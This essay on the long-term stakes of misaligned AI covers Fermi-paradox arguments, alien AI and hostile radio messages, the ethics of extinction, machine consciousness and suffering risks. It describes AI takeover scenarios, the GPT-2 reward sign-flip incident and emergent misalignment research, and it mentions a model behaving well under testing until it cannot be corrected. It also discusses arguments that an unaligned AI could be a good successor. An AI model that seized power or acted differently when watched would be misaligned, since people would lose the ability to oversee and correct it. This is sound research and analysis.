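Olson and Ord conclude that every independent danger that all civilisations face on the way to expansion is more likely than we would otherwise think. These dangers include an AI that kills people and then breaks down. An AI that kills people and then spreads does reach expansion, so it counts as a success in q. If their reasoning is right, we should consider human extinction more likely and the interplanetary scenario less likely.

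They acknowledge reasons to doubt the self-indication assumption and suggest a practical test. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to develop tiny interstellar probes, aims for 20 per cent of the speed of light. If much higher speeds come to look practical, the prediction about v would fail, and so would the case for extra pessimism about survival. Ord also co-wrote the paper that found the silence to be only very weak evidence of extinction. That paper reaches a different conclusion about survival largely because it does not use the self-indication assumption.

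### Machines that expand without being seen

Advanced machines might also be common but hard to notice. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once a civilisation has AI that can run industry in space, spreading to other stars takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some will do it. He expects rational machines to send small probes that carry archives, genomes and instruments. These probes would use little power, limit their own copying and avoid planets with life.

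A 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as nine hours of sunlight on a square kilometre near Earth. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. Ivliev considers this rational whenever

pV > c

where V is the value the civilisation places on its survival, p is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it if it had no backups, and c is the cost of the probes. The condition omits the chance, r, that the probes themselves cause a catastrophe, perhaps by turning into rivals. With that included, it becomes pV > c + rV. If r is larger than p, sending probes is a mistake however cheap they are.

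Surveys for waste heat would miss such probes, but Ivliev still thinks the silence is informative. If even one old civilisation had spread this way within reach of us, he would expect some trace in the Solar System or nearby. His explanation is that no civilisation close enough has ever developed autonomous space industry. He admits that small, inactive objects would be very hard to find, and suggests searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits.

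Ivliev's hypothesis has less effect on the evidence about misaligned AI. It explains quiet machines by particular goals, such as preserving knowledge and leaving living worlds alone. A system that wanted as much electricity as possible would have no reason to stop at a few small probes, and its waste heat would be visible. Ivliev also argues that universal refusal to expand is implausible because a single exception could fill a region. By the same reasoning, a single highly visible exception would be enough to change what we see in the sky.

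De Visscher's results suggest a more crowded universe. In his main simulation, artificial minds are the dominant intelligence in the Milky Way in 48 per cent of cases and in the universe in over 99 per cent. He suggests that we haven't noticed them because they have no interest in us and waste no energy on signals we could detect. But lack of interest in people would not hide a machine that tried to capture the Sun's energy. There is also no evidence for his assumption that artificial minds would merge whenever they met, so that none acted independently.

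In the grabby aliens model, the empty sky is evidence that alien civilizations expand fast. That inference would fail if they expanded quietly, leaving their territory looking almost the same as empty space. Hanson and colleagues suggest that astronomers could then look for faint circular borders in the sky.

### AI built by aliens

If machines can spread from Earth to other stars, machines built elsewhere could also reach Earth. Naudé argues that any advanced alien civilisation we encounter will probably be an artificial intelligence, and that it would threaten humanity even if people had made their own AI safe. He notes that Ord dismisses this risk in a single paragraph of *The Precipice*.

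One of Naudé's arguments comes from the "dark forest" of Liu Cixin's science fiction, where every civilisation hides because any other might destroy it. He presents this as a game in which Earth can broadcast or stay silent. If Earth broadcasts, the aliens can reply, stay silent or attack. If they attack, Earth loses everything and the aliens benefit by removing a possible future enemy. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens would therefore attack if Earth broadcast, so Earth should stay silent.

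The result follows from the assumption that attacking has no downside for the aliens. Naudé mentions that an attack might reveal the attacker's position to others, but the payoffs leave this out. If the aliens valued removing Earth at 1 and being destroyed by someone else at −100, they should leave Earth alone whenever an attack carried more than a 1 per cent chance of getting them destroyed.

Naudé also argues that because resources are finite, an alien AI would have reason to take the Solar System before people could expand. This is much like the argument that a misaligned AI from Earth would expand, and it depends just as much on the AI's goals. Naudé cautions that both of his arguments may project human habits onto machines, which might instead cooperate or avoid one another.

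Turchin and Denkenberger think aliens are very unlikely to physically reach Earth soon. Because civilisations could differ in age by billions of years, the two spread the chance of an arrival evenly over Earth's history, which gives about one in 40 million for this century. Earth's survival so far isn't enough evidence on its own, because nobody would be here to discuss an earlier arrival. They also cite work on similar cosmic disasters that allows for this and still finds that such disasters are unlikely to happen more than once in a billion years.

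These odds count against Naudé's advice to develop AI faster as a defence. Delaying AI by a century would add very little risk from aliens, and rushing it would do more harm than good if that raised the risk from AI built on Earth by even one in a million.

Turchin and Denkenberger worry more about a message from an alien AI. If its probes were much slower than light, the AI could send instructions by radio for the receivers to build a copy of it. They describe a signal with a beacon to attract attention, pictures that teach a language, an offer of advanced technology, plans for a simple computer, and a program to run on it. The program would be an AI that could learn quickly while keeping its original goals. Once in control, it could turn Earth into another transmitter. Because such messages would lead their receivers to send more copies, they expect these messages to outnumber other kinds.

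For this reason, they regard listening as riskier than sending. Human broadcasts have reached only nearby stars, and if aliens 100 light-years away noticed our first transmissions, sent around 1900, we could not see their reaction before about 2100. An incoming message could come from a billion light-years away, sent long before humans existed. They estimate that listening might expose Earth to 10 billion times as many stars as sending. They think the danger lasts from the invention of computers until people have their own advanced AI.

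The attack works only if the aliens' signals can reach us but their machines have not yet arrived. The same factor of 1 − v³ gives the share of civilisations in that position, so the danger is small if civilisations expand at nearly the speed of light. People would also have to build the computer and run the program, and they could refuse. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that superhuman AI is the natural result of any civilisation that survives, that microscopic self-copying robots are possible, and that civilisations are rarer than one per galaxy.

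They also consider the possibility that a probe already lies dormant in the Solar System and would attack only if people crossed some threshold. Such a probe could outlast the civilisation that built it. They cite an analysis by Sandberg and Armstrong that found deadly probes unlikely because humanity still exists and astronomers see no wars between rival probes. But if the threshold were the creation of a superintelligence, humanity's survival so far would not be reassuring, because nobody on Earth has built one yet.

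## Which populations would be harmed, and how the loss is counted

A spreading misaligned AI could harm four groups: people alive when it takes over, people who would have lived later, aliens, and machine minds, many of which would exist only because of the AI. How bad the outcome is depends on which of these groups matter, and on whether a happy life that never begins is a loss.

Three moral views differ widely on how to count the loss. Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so they count a happy life that never begins as a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody who already exists or will exist in any case. Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness, and its strictest supporters count only suffering.

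### A galaxy of unfeeling machines

Suppose people would have settled the galaxy, and that out of every 1,000 settlers, 990 would have been happy and 10 miserable. Instead, a misaligned AI fills the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. If a happy life counts as +1 and a miserable one as −1, a total utilitarian counts a loss of 980 for every 1,000 settlers. On a person-affecting view, no settler is worse off, because the settlers never exist. Someone who counts only suffering sees an improvement of 10.

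More moderate suffering-focused views could favor either outcome, depending on how much weight they give to misery. If one miserable life outweighs 100 happy ones, the settled galaxy comes to 990 − 1,000 = −10, and the machines are slightly better. If it outweighs only 50, the settled galaxy comes to 990 − 500 = 490, and the machines are much worse.

The total utilitarian's answer also depends on what would have happened without the AI. If a nuclear war would otherwise have killed everyone, and no other civilization would ever have settled the galaxy, then the galaxy would have stayed empty and filling it with machines causes no loss.

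### People alive at the takeover

Almost everyone would count the deaths in a takeover as terrible, although someone who cared only about suffering would object to the fear and pain rather than to the lost years. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote. At the same average, today's population of more than eight billion would lose over 320 billion years of life.

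If everyone dies in the takeover, the harm to them is the same whether or not the AI ever leaves Earth. Bostrom concluded that if only these deaths matter, preventing extinction is very important but on roughly the same scale as fighting poverty, hunger and disease.

However, he added that some people alive today might survive to enjoy the resources of other stars if medicine learned to stop ageing, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. If more resources kept making a life longer and richer, even a 1 per cent chance would be worth an enormous amount to them. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want technology to advance quickly as well as safely, so that the present generation lived to benefit.

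Matthew Barnett's essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) gives an example of this conflict, in which delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. If ageing kills about 40 million people a year, the delay leads to four billion deaths, while the lower risk saves an average of 80 million of the people now alive. If only those deaths count, a one-point reduction could justify a delay of at most two years. For a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's assumptions, it could justify a delay of 10 million years, or 1 per cent of the billion years that galaxies would remain settled.

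Some people would accept the 100-year delay because they value the survival of the human species in addition to the lives of the people in it. Barnett rejects this as speciesist. He thinks extinction from AI would be bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive, and that it would not be far worse than billions of people dying from ageing over several decades.

### People who would have lived later

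Total utilitarians care about the size of the galaxy because of how many people it could hold. Bostrom's estimates cover only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. He notes that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that aliens won't settle parts of it before people arrive.

| Step | Digital minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
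| Number each star supports at once | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The figure of 10²⁵ digital minds per star comes from dividing one estimate by another. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. For a star like the Sun, that is about 40 watts per mind, roughly twice what a human brain uses. The computer would depend on molecular machinery that exists only as a design. The biological column doesn't depend on such machinery, but it assumes that an average star could support ten billion people.

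Bostrom's count of lives per century in effect assumes that each person lives for 100 years. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the digital figure works out to about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which he rounds up. He also mentions an estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on how fast the supercluster's entropy increases, but sets it aside because no known technology could use all of that lost energy.

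These losses come from delay. A misaligned AI that kept the supercluster for a billion years would prevent ten million centuries of settlement. That is a loss of 10³⁰ lives if they are biological, or 10⁴⁵ if they are digital. If simulating a brain took a thousand times more computing than Bostrom assumed, the digital estimate would still be 10⁴² lives.

Bostrom assumes that most of these lives would be worth living, and argues that people don't have to be utilitarians to regret their absence. Someone who values friendship, character or beauty could regret it too, as long as they think more of these things is always better and it doesn't matter when they exist. Someone who values variety might think that the trillionth happy world adds less than the first, but the loss is still huge if even one important part of what they value doesn't diminish in this way.

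On a person-affecting view, almost none of the loss counts. Who will be alive in 2300 depends on which sperm meets which egg over the next few centuries, and almost any large policy change would alter that. Stopping a misaligned AI would therefore bring people into existence without making any particular future person better off. Bostrom accepts that a person-affecting view gives no general reason to care which future people exist.

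### Aliens

An AI from Earth could destroy an alien civilisation, take over a planet where one would have evolved, or occupy stars that one would have settled. If the aliens' lives would have been good, total utilitarians count all three as losses.

A person-affecting view seems to give more weight to distant aliens than to future humans. Nothing people do now can affect a species a billion light-years away until a signal or a probe arrives, so the same individuals will be living there at that moment whatever happens on Earth. The AI would therefore harm beings who were going to exist in any case. Aliens who would have been born after the probes arrived are in the same position as humans in 2300, because whether they exist depends on what happens on Earth.

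Work on AI safety mostly leaves aliens out. Magnus Vinding argues that a field concerned only with human survival would probably give other civilisations little or no thought. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which quotes this argument, is the first essay in Maxime Riché's 2025 series on how aliens should change longtermist priorities.

Riché's argument combines two hypotheses. The civ-saturation hypothesis is that if humanity never creates a spacefaring civilisation, others will eventually take most of the resources that humanity's would have taken. The civ-similarity hypothesis is that these other civilisations will, on average, do about as much good with each unit of resources as humanity's would. If both are true, whether a civilisation from Earth ever spreads matters little compared with how good that civilisation is.

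His best guess is that other civilisations would recover at least 84 per cent of humanity's share. He guesses that they would do 95 to 99 per cent as much good with each unit as humanity would, but uses 90 per cent to be cautious. Multiplying 84 per cent by 90 per cent gives about 75 per cent, so human extinction would lose only about a quarter of what humanity's expansion is worth on average.

### A model with aliens in it

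Riché turns this into a simple formula for the expected value of the future:

U = S × P(A|S) + (1 − S) × C

S is the probability that a civilisation from Earth spreads through space, whether people or a misaligned AI runs it. P(A|S) is the probability that it is aligned, given that it spreads. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. C is what aliens would achieve with the same resources if nothing spread from Earth.

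In his optimistic case, there is a 50 per cent chance of alignment. An aligned civilisation always spreads, and a misaligned one spreads half the time. So S is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and P(A|S) is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. C is 75 per cent of that:

C = 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5

U = 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63

If no aliens would ever use the resources, extinction and a spreading misaligned AI are equally bad, because both are worth 0. With C at 0.5, extinction is worth 0.5, but the spreading AI is still worth 0 because it takes the resources aliens would have used. The table shows how much U rises from a shift of 10 percentage points of probability.

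| Change | No aliens (C = 0) | Riché's case (C = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation from Earth is more likely to spread, with the same share aligned | 0.067 | 0.017 |
| A misaligned AI is less likely to spread | 0 | 0.05 |
| A spreading civilisation is more likely to be aligned | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics would lose three quarters of its value for the far future. But the reasons for preventing the deaths of people alive now would be just as strong.

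The model sets C at 75 per cent of P(A|S), so anyone who expects humanity to fail must expect most aliens to fail too. In Riché's pessimistic case, the chance of alignment is 1 per cent and C is about 0.015, so a misaligned AI that spreads takes resources that aliens would mostly have wasted. If aliens did much better than us, with C at 0.5 and P(A|S) at 0.02, human extinction would score far higher than human survival under the formula. Riché says that anyone who thinks humanity is unusually bad at alignment, or has unusually bad values, should use a ratio above 75 per cent, and perhaps above 100 per cent.

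### Where the 84 per cent comes from

The estimate depends on which of two theories of rational decision is used. Under causal decision theory, you consider only what your choice causes, while under evidential decision theory you consider everything your choice is evidence for. A large enough universe could contain copies of you that are identical down to the position of every particle and decide whatever you decide. An evidential decision theorist counts the results of their decisions along with yours.

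For example, suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. An empty one contains a single humanity, which could take 100 galaxies that nobody else would use. A crowded one contains 50 copies of humanity, far apart. Each could take only 10 galaxies, and if it died out, its alien neighbours would take 9 of them. Someone who counts only the humanity they belong to expects it to take 55 galaxies on average, of which aliens would take 4.5, or 8 per cent, if it died out. Someone who counts every copy expects 300 galaxies, of which aliens would take 225, or 75 per cent, if every copy died out. The crowded universe counts for much more in the second calculation because it contains more copies.

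*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, the fifth part of the series, applies this reasoning to published estimates of how common civilisations are. Riché obtained the 84 per cent by measuring areas on a graph from a 2022 simulation by Tristan Cook. A more cautious estimate of 64 per cent comes from a 2019 analysis by Finnveden, in which humanity would get about 5 per cent of the reachable universe and 36 per cent of that share would go unused without us.

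Riché says the saturation hypothesis is mostly wrong under causal decision theory. It would be at most 50 per cent correct on Cook's figures and at most 1 per cent correct on Finnveden's, which in the optimistic case would put C between almost nothing and 0.3. Riché thinks people who are unsure which theory is right should still act mostly on evidential decision theory, because it gives them influence over far more decisions. But this gives nearly all the weight to the theory with the largest numbers, even if someone thinks it is probably wrong.

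If people died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth in the one to two billion years that it may remain habitable, which would reduce the loss. This would not happen if a misaligned AI kept control of the planet. The loss would be greater if aliens arrived much later than people would have, because stars would have burned more of their fuel, leaving less to use.

### Objections to the comparison with aliens

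The philosopher William MacAskill raised some of these ideas before Riché, in a 2023 comment that Riché quotes. He wrote that someone could reasonably give a 90 per cent chance to another technological species evolving on Earth, and the same chance to aliens settling the solar systems we would have settled. Ord replied that he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe. If Ord is right, C is zero and Riché's conclusions don't follow.

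One reader of the series objected to the similarity hypothesis, arguing that people can influence which of many ways the human future goes but can't influence what aliens do. In the optimistic case, if human effort raised P(A|S) from 0.67 to 0.9 and left C at 0.5, the advantage of a civilisation from Earth over extinction would rise from 0.17 to 0.4. Riché answered that his hypothesis compares the average results of human and alien civilisations, not how much anyone can change them. Aliens can presumably steer their own futures too, so human influence is a reason to expect a better future from humanity than from aliens only if people would steer better.

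In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz accept that animals that evolved later, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space if people died out. They expect a human future to be better than these alternatives by human standards, because what people would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and brains, so their descendants are more likely to create it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks aliens would plausibly be less compassionate than people. But he adds that human settlement might contain more of what people recognise as suffering, because its minds would be more like ours.

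An astrobiologist who replied to Riché thought the subject too speculative to guide millions of dollars in donations. Aliens might behave in complicated ways without being conscious, so the astrobiologist would want to test them against a perfect theory of consciousness before relying on them to replace us. Another reader answered that deep uncertainty doesn't justify treating the effect on aliens as zero. If nobody can estimate that effect, we can't say whether preventing human extinction makes the universe better or worse overall.

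### "Plan B"

In Riché's model, there is value in making misaligned AI less likely to spread, an approach he calls "Plan B" AI safety. One way to do this would be to train early AI systems to prefer not to colonise space. If developers later found that a system reliably accepted correction, they could remove this preference, so an aligned AI could still colonise space.

Riché estimates that in the optimistic case this is half as valuable as improving alignment, and in the pessimistic case 1.5 per cent as valuable. These figures become 56 and 19 per cent when he accounts for probabilities close to 0 or 1 usually being harder to shift.

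Riché thinks developers could give a system such a preference if they had at least some control over its values. But like any other aversion to leaving Earth, the preference would have to survive the training failure that a takeover implies, and it would have to apply to anything the system built.

Plan B would not help people on Earth, who might all die even if it worked. In Riché's model, controlling early, weak AI systems would also make the far future worse if it only delayed the disaster until a stronger AI could survive and spread. This is because the weak systems are the most likely to kill everyone and then break down, which would leave the galaxy to aliens. Riché thinks this is unlikely to make such work harmful overall, but he doesn't rule it out. The calculation also leaves out the extra years that people alive today would gain from the delay.

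### Machine minds

The parts of Riché's model described so far assume that a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing. That could be wrong if the AI is conscious or creates conscious minds. The AI or those minds might also suffer, which would make its future worse than an empty one.

In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed which misaligned AIs might be good successors to humanity. He would count an AI as a good successor only if he preferred giving it control to taking a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that the value of unaligned AIs' own flourishing would make up for about 25 per cent of what people would lose by building them, but he said that further thought could move this figure to zero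 or to above 90 per cent.

His most favourable case was an AI that developed much as people did. Developers might simulate evolution until a civilisation appeared, then give that civilisation control of the real world. He argued that if people would want another species to risk giving them control, the golden rule gives people some reason to do the same. He called the scheme implausible as a way to build AI, but used it to show that at least some misaligned AIs could be good successors.

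Christiano treats whether an AI deserves moral concern and whether it would do good as separate questions. It might be wrong to mistreat a conscious AI and still disastrous to give it control of the galaxy. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano objects to comparing AI systems to children and suggests it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. He also worries that companies could make AIs extremely good at seeming sympathetic, so that anyone who refused to hand over control would look cruel.

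Barnett is more hopeful about AIs that don't share human preferences. He points out that even paperclip maximisers could be conscious and enjoy making paperclips, much as a person enjoys a luxury watch. Octopuses and people may both be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may arise in many kinds of complex mind. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. Because developers train AI on human writing, its values may also be less strange than the paperclip example suggests.

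Barnett also doubts that aligned AI would do much better by utilitarian standards. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. They mostly want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and they breed billions of animals for food. Whoever was in charge, the number of conscious machines would depend mainly on whether they were cheaper to use than unconscious ones. Barnett concludes that for a total utilitarian, alignment could plausibly be good, bad or roughly neutral. He still thinks aligning AI is worthwhile because it would benefit people alive at the time.

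How the machines' happiness compares with what humanity would lose depends on how people would have used the stars. If a misaligned AI used a millionth of each star's energy to run happy minds that looked after its factories, then on Bostrom's figures each star would support 10¹⁹ of them. That is a billion times the number of biological people a star could support, so a total utilitarian could consider the AI's future vastly better than a biological human one. But if people would have used all of each star's energy to run happy digital minds, the AI's future would contain only a millionth as many, and a total utilitarian could consider it vastly worse.

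Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, expects minds made for work to matter far less in total than whatever an AI or its makers deliberately create. He considers a misaligned AI somewhat worse than no civilisation from Earth, because aliens might have used the resources, but considerably better than the resources going unused for ever. The writer Wei Dai's best guess is that a universe under a misaligned AI would be worse than nothing, partly because he gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics.

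Barnett's point about human training data also has a weakness. The AI in this scenario has already seized power, probably by lying, stealing or killing, and Finnveden argues that this is evidence about its values. Developers will try to train systems not to disempower people, so a system that does it anyway has probably rejected some of what they tried to teach it. Even if human writing gives most AI systems fairly decent values, the one that takes over could be an exception.

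If a misaligned AI's future has even modest value, Plan B could do more harm than good. Suppose that future is worth 0.25, in line with Christiano's guess, and so are the futures of misaligned AIs built by aliens. In Riché's optimistic case, C rises to 0.56, so an AI that spreads still reduces the future's value by 0.31. In the pessimistic case, C is only 0.2, so stopping the AI from spreading makes the future slightly worse.

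Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time deciding what other kinds of mind should exist. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a compromise for a future in which people hand control to AIs that pursue what is good. People could govern the region around Earth by present human values, while AIs used more distant space to create as much value as possible. Keeping the Local Group for people would take less than three billionths of the galaxies within reach. A misaligned AI would have no reason to offer such a deal, so people would have to make it while they were still in control.

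## How a nearly correct objective could produce suffering

An AI whose only goal was to get electricity would have no reason to create minds unless they helped it get more. A nearly aligned AI might fill whole galaxies with minds because its makers had asked it to. If its objective were wrong in one crucial respect, those minds could suffer terribly, so some writers fear a nearly aligned AI more than a completely misaligned one.

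Brian Tomasik makes the argument on his website, Reducing Suffering, with two examples. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect description of human values, V, and is told to maximise it, but a fault makes it maximise −V. The AI then fills every galaxy it can reach with the things people consider worst. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong, and the minds it builds have severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik expects a far lower density of suffering in MisconfiguredMinds than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering. He hopes SignFlip is unrealistic and considers both examples too simple.

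Something like SignFlip has happened with written instructions. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an email about Podesta's account was genuine. Hackers had sent it. The staff member who answered meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into the account, whereas a typo that produced gibberish would have done no harm.

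*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes a near miss that could happen without a typing error. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that learned human values from the historical record could give too much weight to views like this and enforce them everywhere.

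### When more alignment makes things worse

If nobody tried to align AI, there would be almost no near misses, because no AI would be aimed at human values at all. If alignment were perfect, there would be none either. Tomasik concludes that the risk must peak somewhere in between. To see the shape, let x be the chance that an AI's objective refers to people's well-being, and suppose x is also the chance that such an objective gets everything crucial right. The chance of a near miss is then

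x(1 − x)

which is 9 per cent at x = 0.1, 25 per cent at x = 0.5 and 9 per cent again at x = 0.9. Nobody knows which side of the peak current research is on. The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering. Tomasik notes that an AI with no interest in people would have no inhibition against simulating them in agony if that were useful, whereas a near miss might at least get that much right.

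The kind of objective matters too. Tomasik compares three utilitarian objectives, which do differently against the two errors.

| What the objective counts | If its sign is reversed | If its idea of happiness is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only suffering | As much suffering as possible | Few new minds, so little harm |
| Happiness and suffering | As much suffering as possible | Vast numbers of damaged minds |
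| Only happiness | No happiness, but no drive to create suffering | Vast numbers of damaged minds |

People who want to reduce suffering therefore risk increasing it if they give an AI that goal. Suppose that, by default, the future would contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. The AI could remove that millionth at best, but if its goal were reversed, it would create the full amount. Giving an AI this goal would then increase expected suffering if the chance of a reversal were more than one in a million. Tomasik chose the millionth only as an illustration, and he is undecided on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good overall.

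### The sign error at OpenAI

A real training run has had its sign reversed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People read four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then trained GPT-2 to get high scores from it. Because a model can often raise such a score by writing nonsense, they subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary text:

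R = r − βK

Here r is the reward model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and K is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original GPT-2.

During a tidying-up of the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would give −r + βK, which encourages the model to stray from ordinary text, and the researchers would have found gibberish in the morning. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The most natural reading is that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and left only the reward reversed:

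−(r + βK) = −r − βK

OpenAI has never published the exact change. In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, an educational video script, Jai and Writer (2024) guess that one deleted minus sign affected both parts of the formula.

The instructions told the human raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. GPT-2 therefore learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented this by letting any rater stop the training.

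The model stayed so competent because ideal training reweights the text it could already produce, multiplying the original probability of each text by e^(r/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and two continuations start out equally likely, a cheerful one with a score of 1 and an obscene one with a score of −1. After correct training, the model picks the cheerful one 98 per cent of the time. If the reward is reversed, it picks the obscene one equally often and writes just as fluently. Good feedback made matters worse because, in Jai and Writer's account, the raters kept marking the obscene text down and the faulty code turned each low rating into encouragement.

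The incident shows that software can keep running with a reversed sign, and that the error can leave a system's abilities intact. It is weaker evidence that such an error could cause a catastrophe. GPT-2 wrote passages of about 24 tokens (words or parts of words), and anyone who read a few of them could see the fault, so a developer would be very unlikely to release a model like that. The danger would be greater if the reversal happened late in training, to a model that already understood it was being tested and could behave well until nobody was able to correct it.

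The model also produced the worst text according to a rating scheme, which isn't the same as the worst outcome for people. If a sign error reversed the score of the electricity system described earlier, the system would shut down power stations. That could kill many people, but the reversed score would give the system no reason to torture anyone. A reversed objective can aim at suffering only if the original describes suffering as something to avoid.

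### Models that turn harmful after narrow training

More recent experiments suggest that a model can change broadly for the worse without a reversed sign. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Nature Asia's Japanese summary reports that the retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the retrained model said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and found it in several other models.

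Whether training on insecure code causes broad misalignment depends partly on the code's apparent purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user. When the training examples gave a harmless reason for the code, such as a class on computer security, the broad misalignment did not appear. One interpretation is that the model learns what sort of character would write such code and then plays that character elsewhere. The researchers still consider much of the mechanism unexplained.

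*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task it was trained on, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. It also cites a survey in which experts failed to predict such broad effects.

In these models, a small amount of bad training produced answers that people recognise at once as evil. This matters for near misses, which people usually expect to be rare because a random error should scramble a system's values rather than invert them. But most of GPT-4o's answers to the unrelated questions were still acceptable, and expressing a stock villain's opinions is very different from having a stable goal of causing as much suffering as possible. The researchers also chose harmful examples on purpose, and developers who know about the effect can test for it.

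### The types of s-risk

A system can cause suffering without aiming at it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide* uses Tobias Baumann's classification, which divides s-risks by their cause. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of an agent pursuing some other goal. An agential s-risk is one that an agent causes intentionally, for its own sake or as a means to an end. A natural s-risk occurs without any agent's involvement, for example if animals were suffering on many planets that nobody had visited.

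Sotala and Gloor define three kinds of suffering outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a population suffers so much that the total exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, miserable lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history. A huge and mostly happy civilisation could therefore be an astronomical suffering outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings alongside 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

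Many of these scenarios involve conscious machines, but not all of them depend on it.

| Route | Aims at suffering? | Needs conscious machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign | Yes | No, since the AI could keep people or animals alive |
| Wrong idea of happiness | No | Only if the new minds are digital |
| Worker programs that feel pain | No | Yes |
| Detailed simulations | No | Yes |
| Spreading wildlife to other planets | No | No |
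| Threats against another AI | Only as a means | No |
| Cruelty or revenge | Yes | No |

If machines can't be conscious, the worker and simulation routes couldn't produce suffering. The other routes still could, but on a far smaller scale, because biological victims need food, air and room.

### Workers and simulations

Sotala and Gloor reason that pain probably evolved because it is a simple way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of worker robots or subordinate programs might give them pain for the same reason. Tomasik calls such programs "suffering subroutines". People evolved empathy partly because they had to live together, but a single AI with no equals would not need empathy for that reason.

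They also consider whether the workers would have pleasures to make up for their suffering. According to a hypothesis in psychology, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away in fear, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills, strength and friendships. An AI that tightly controlled its workers might want the specific responses but have little use for workers who developed friendships and strength of their own, so its workers might feel fear but never joy.

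This argument depends on a chain of guesses. Evolution could only make small changes to existing animals, whereas an AI could design its workers from scratch and might find a control signal that involved no feeling. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which a setback would feel merely less good. This route is most plausible if very simple processes can suffer, because an AI would then create suffering without noticing. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it would be much rarer.

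Simulations are the other likely by-product. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to predict how they would behave, and if the simulated people were conscious, it might put them through awful experiences and then delete them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. The AI might also rerun the evolution of life many times to estimate how common other civilisations are, and each run could include hundreds of millions of years of animals being eaten or starving. If it used a billionth of its computing power this way, Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ digital minds per star would imply 10¹⁶ simulated minds around each star, over a million times the number of people alive today. An AI might learn just as much from a rough simulation in which nobody felt anything, but it would have no reason to prefer the rough one unless it needed less computing power.

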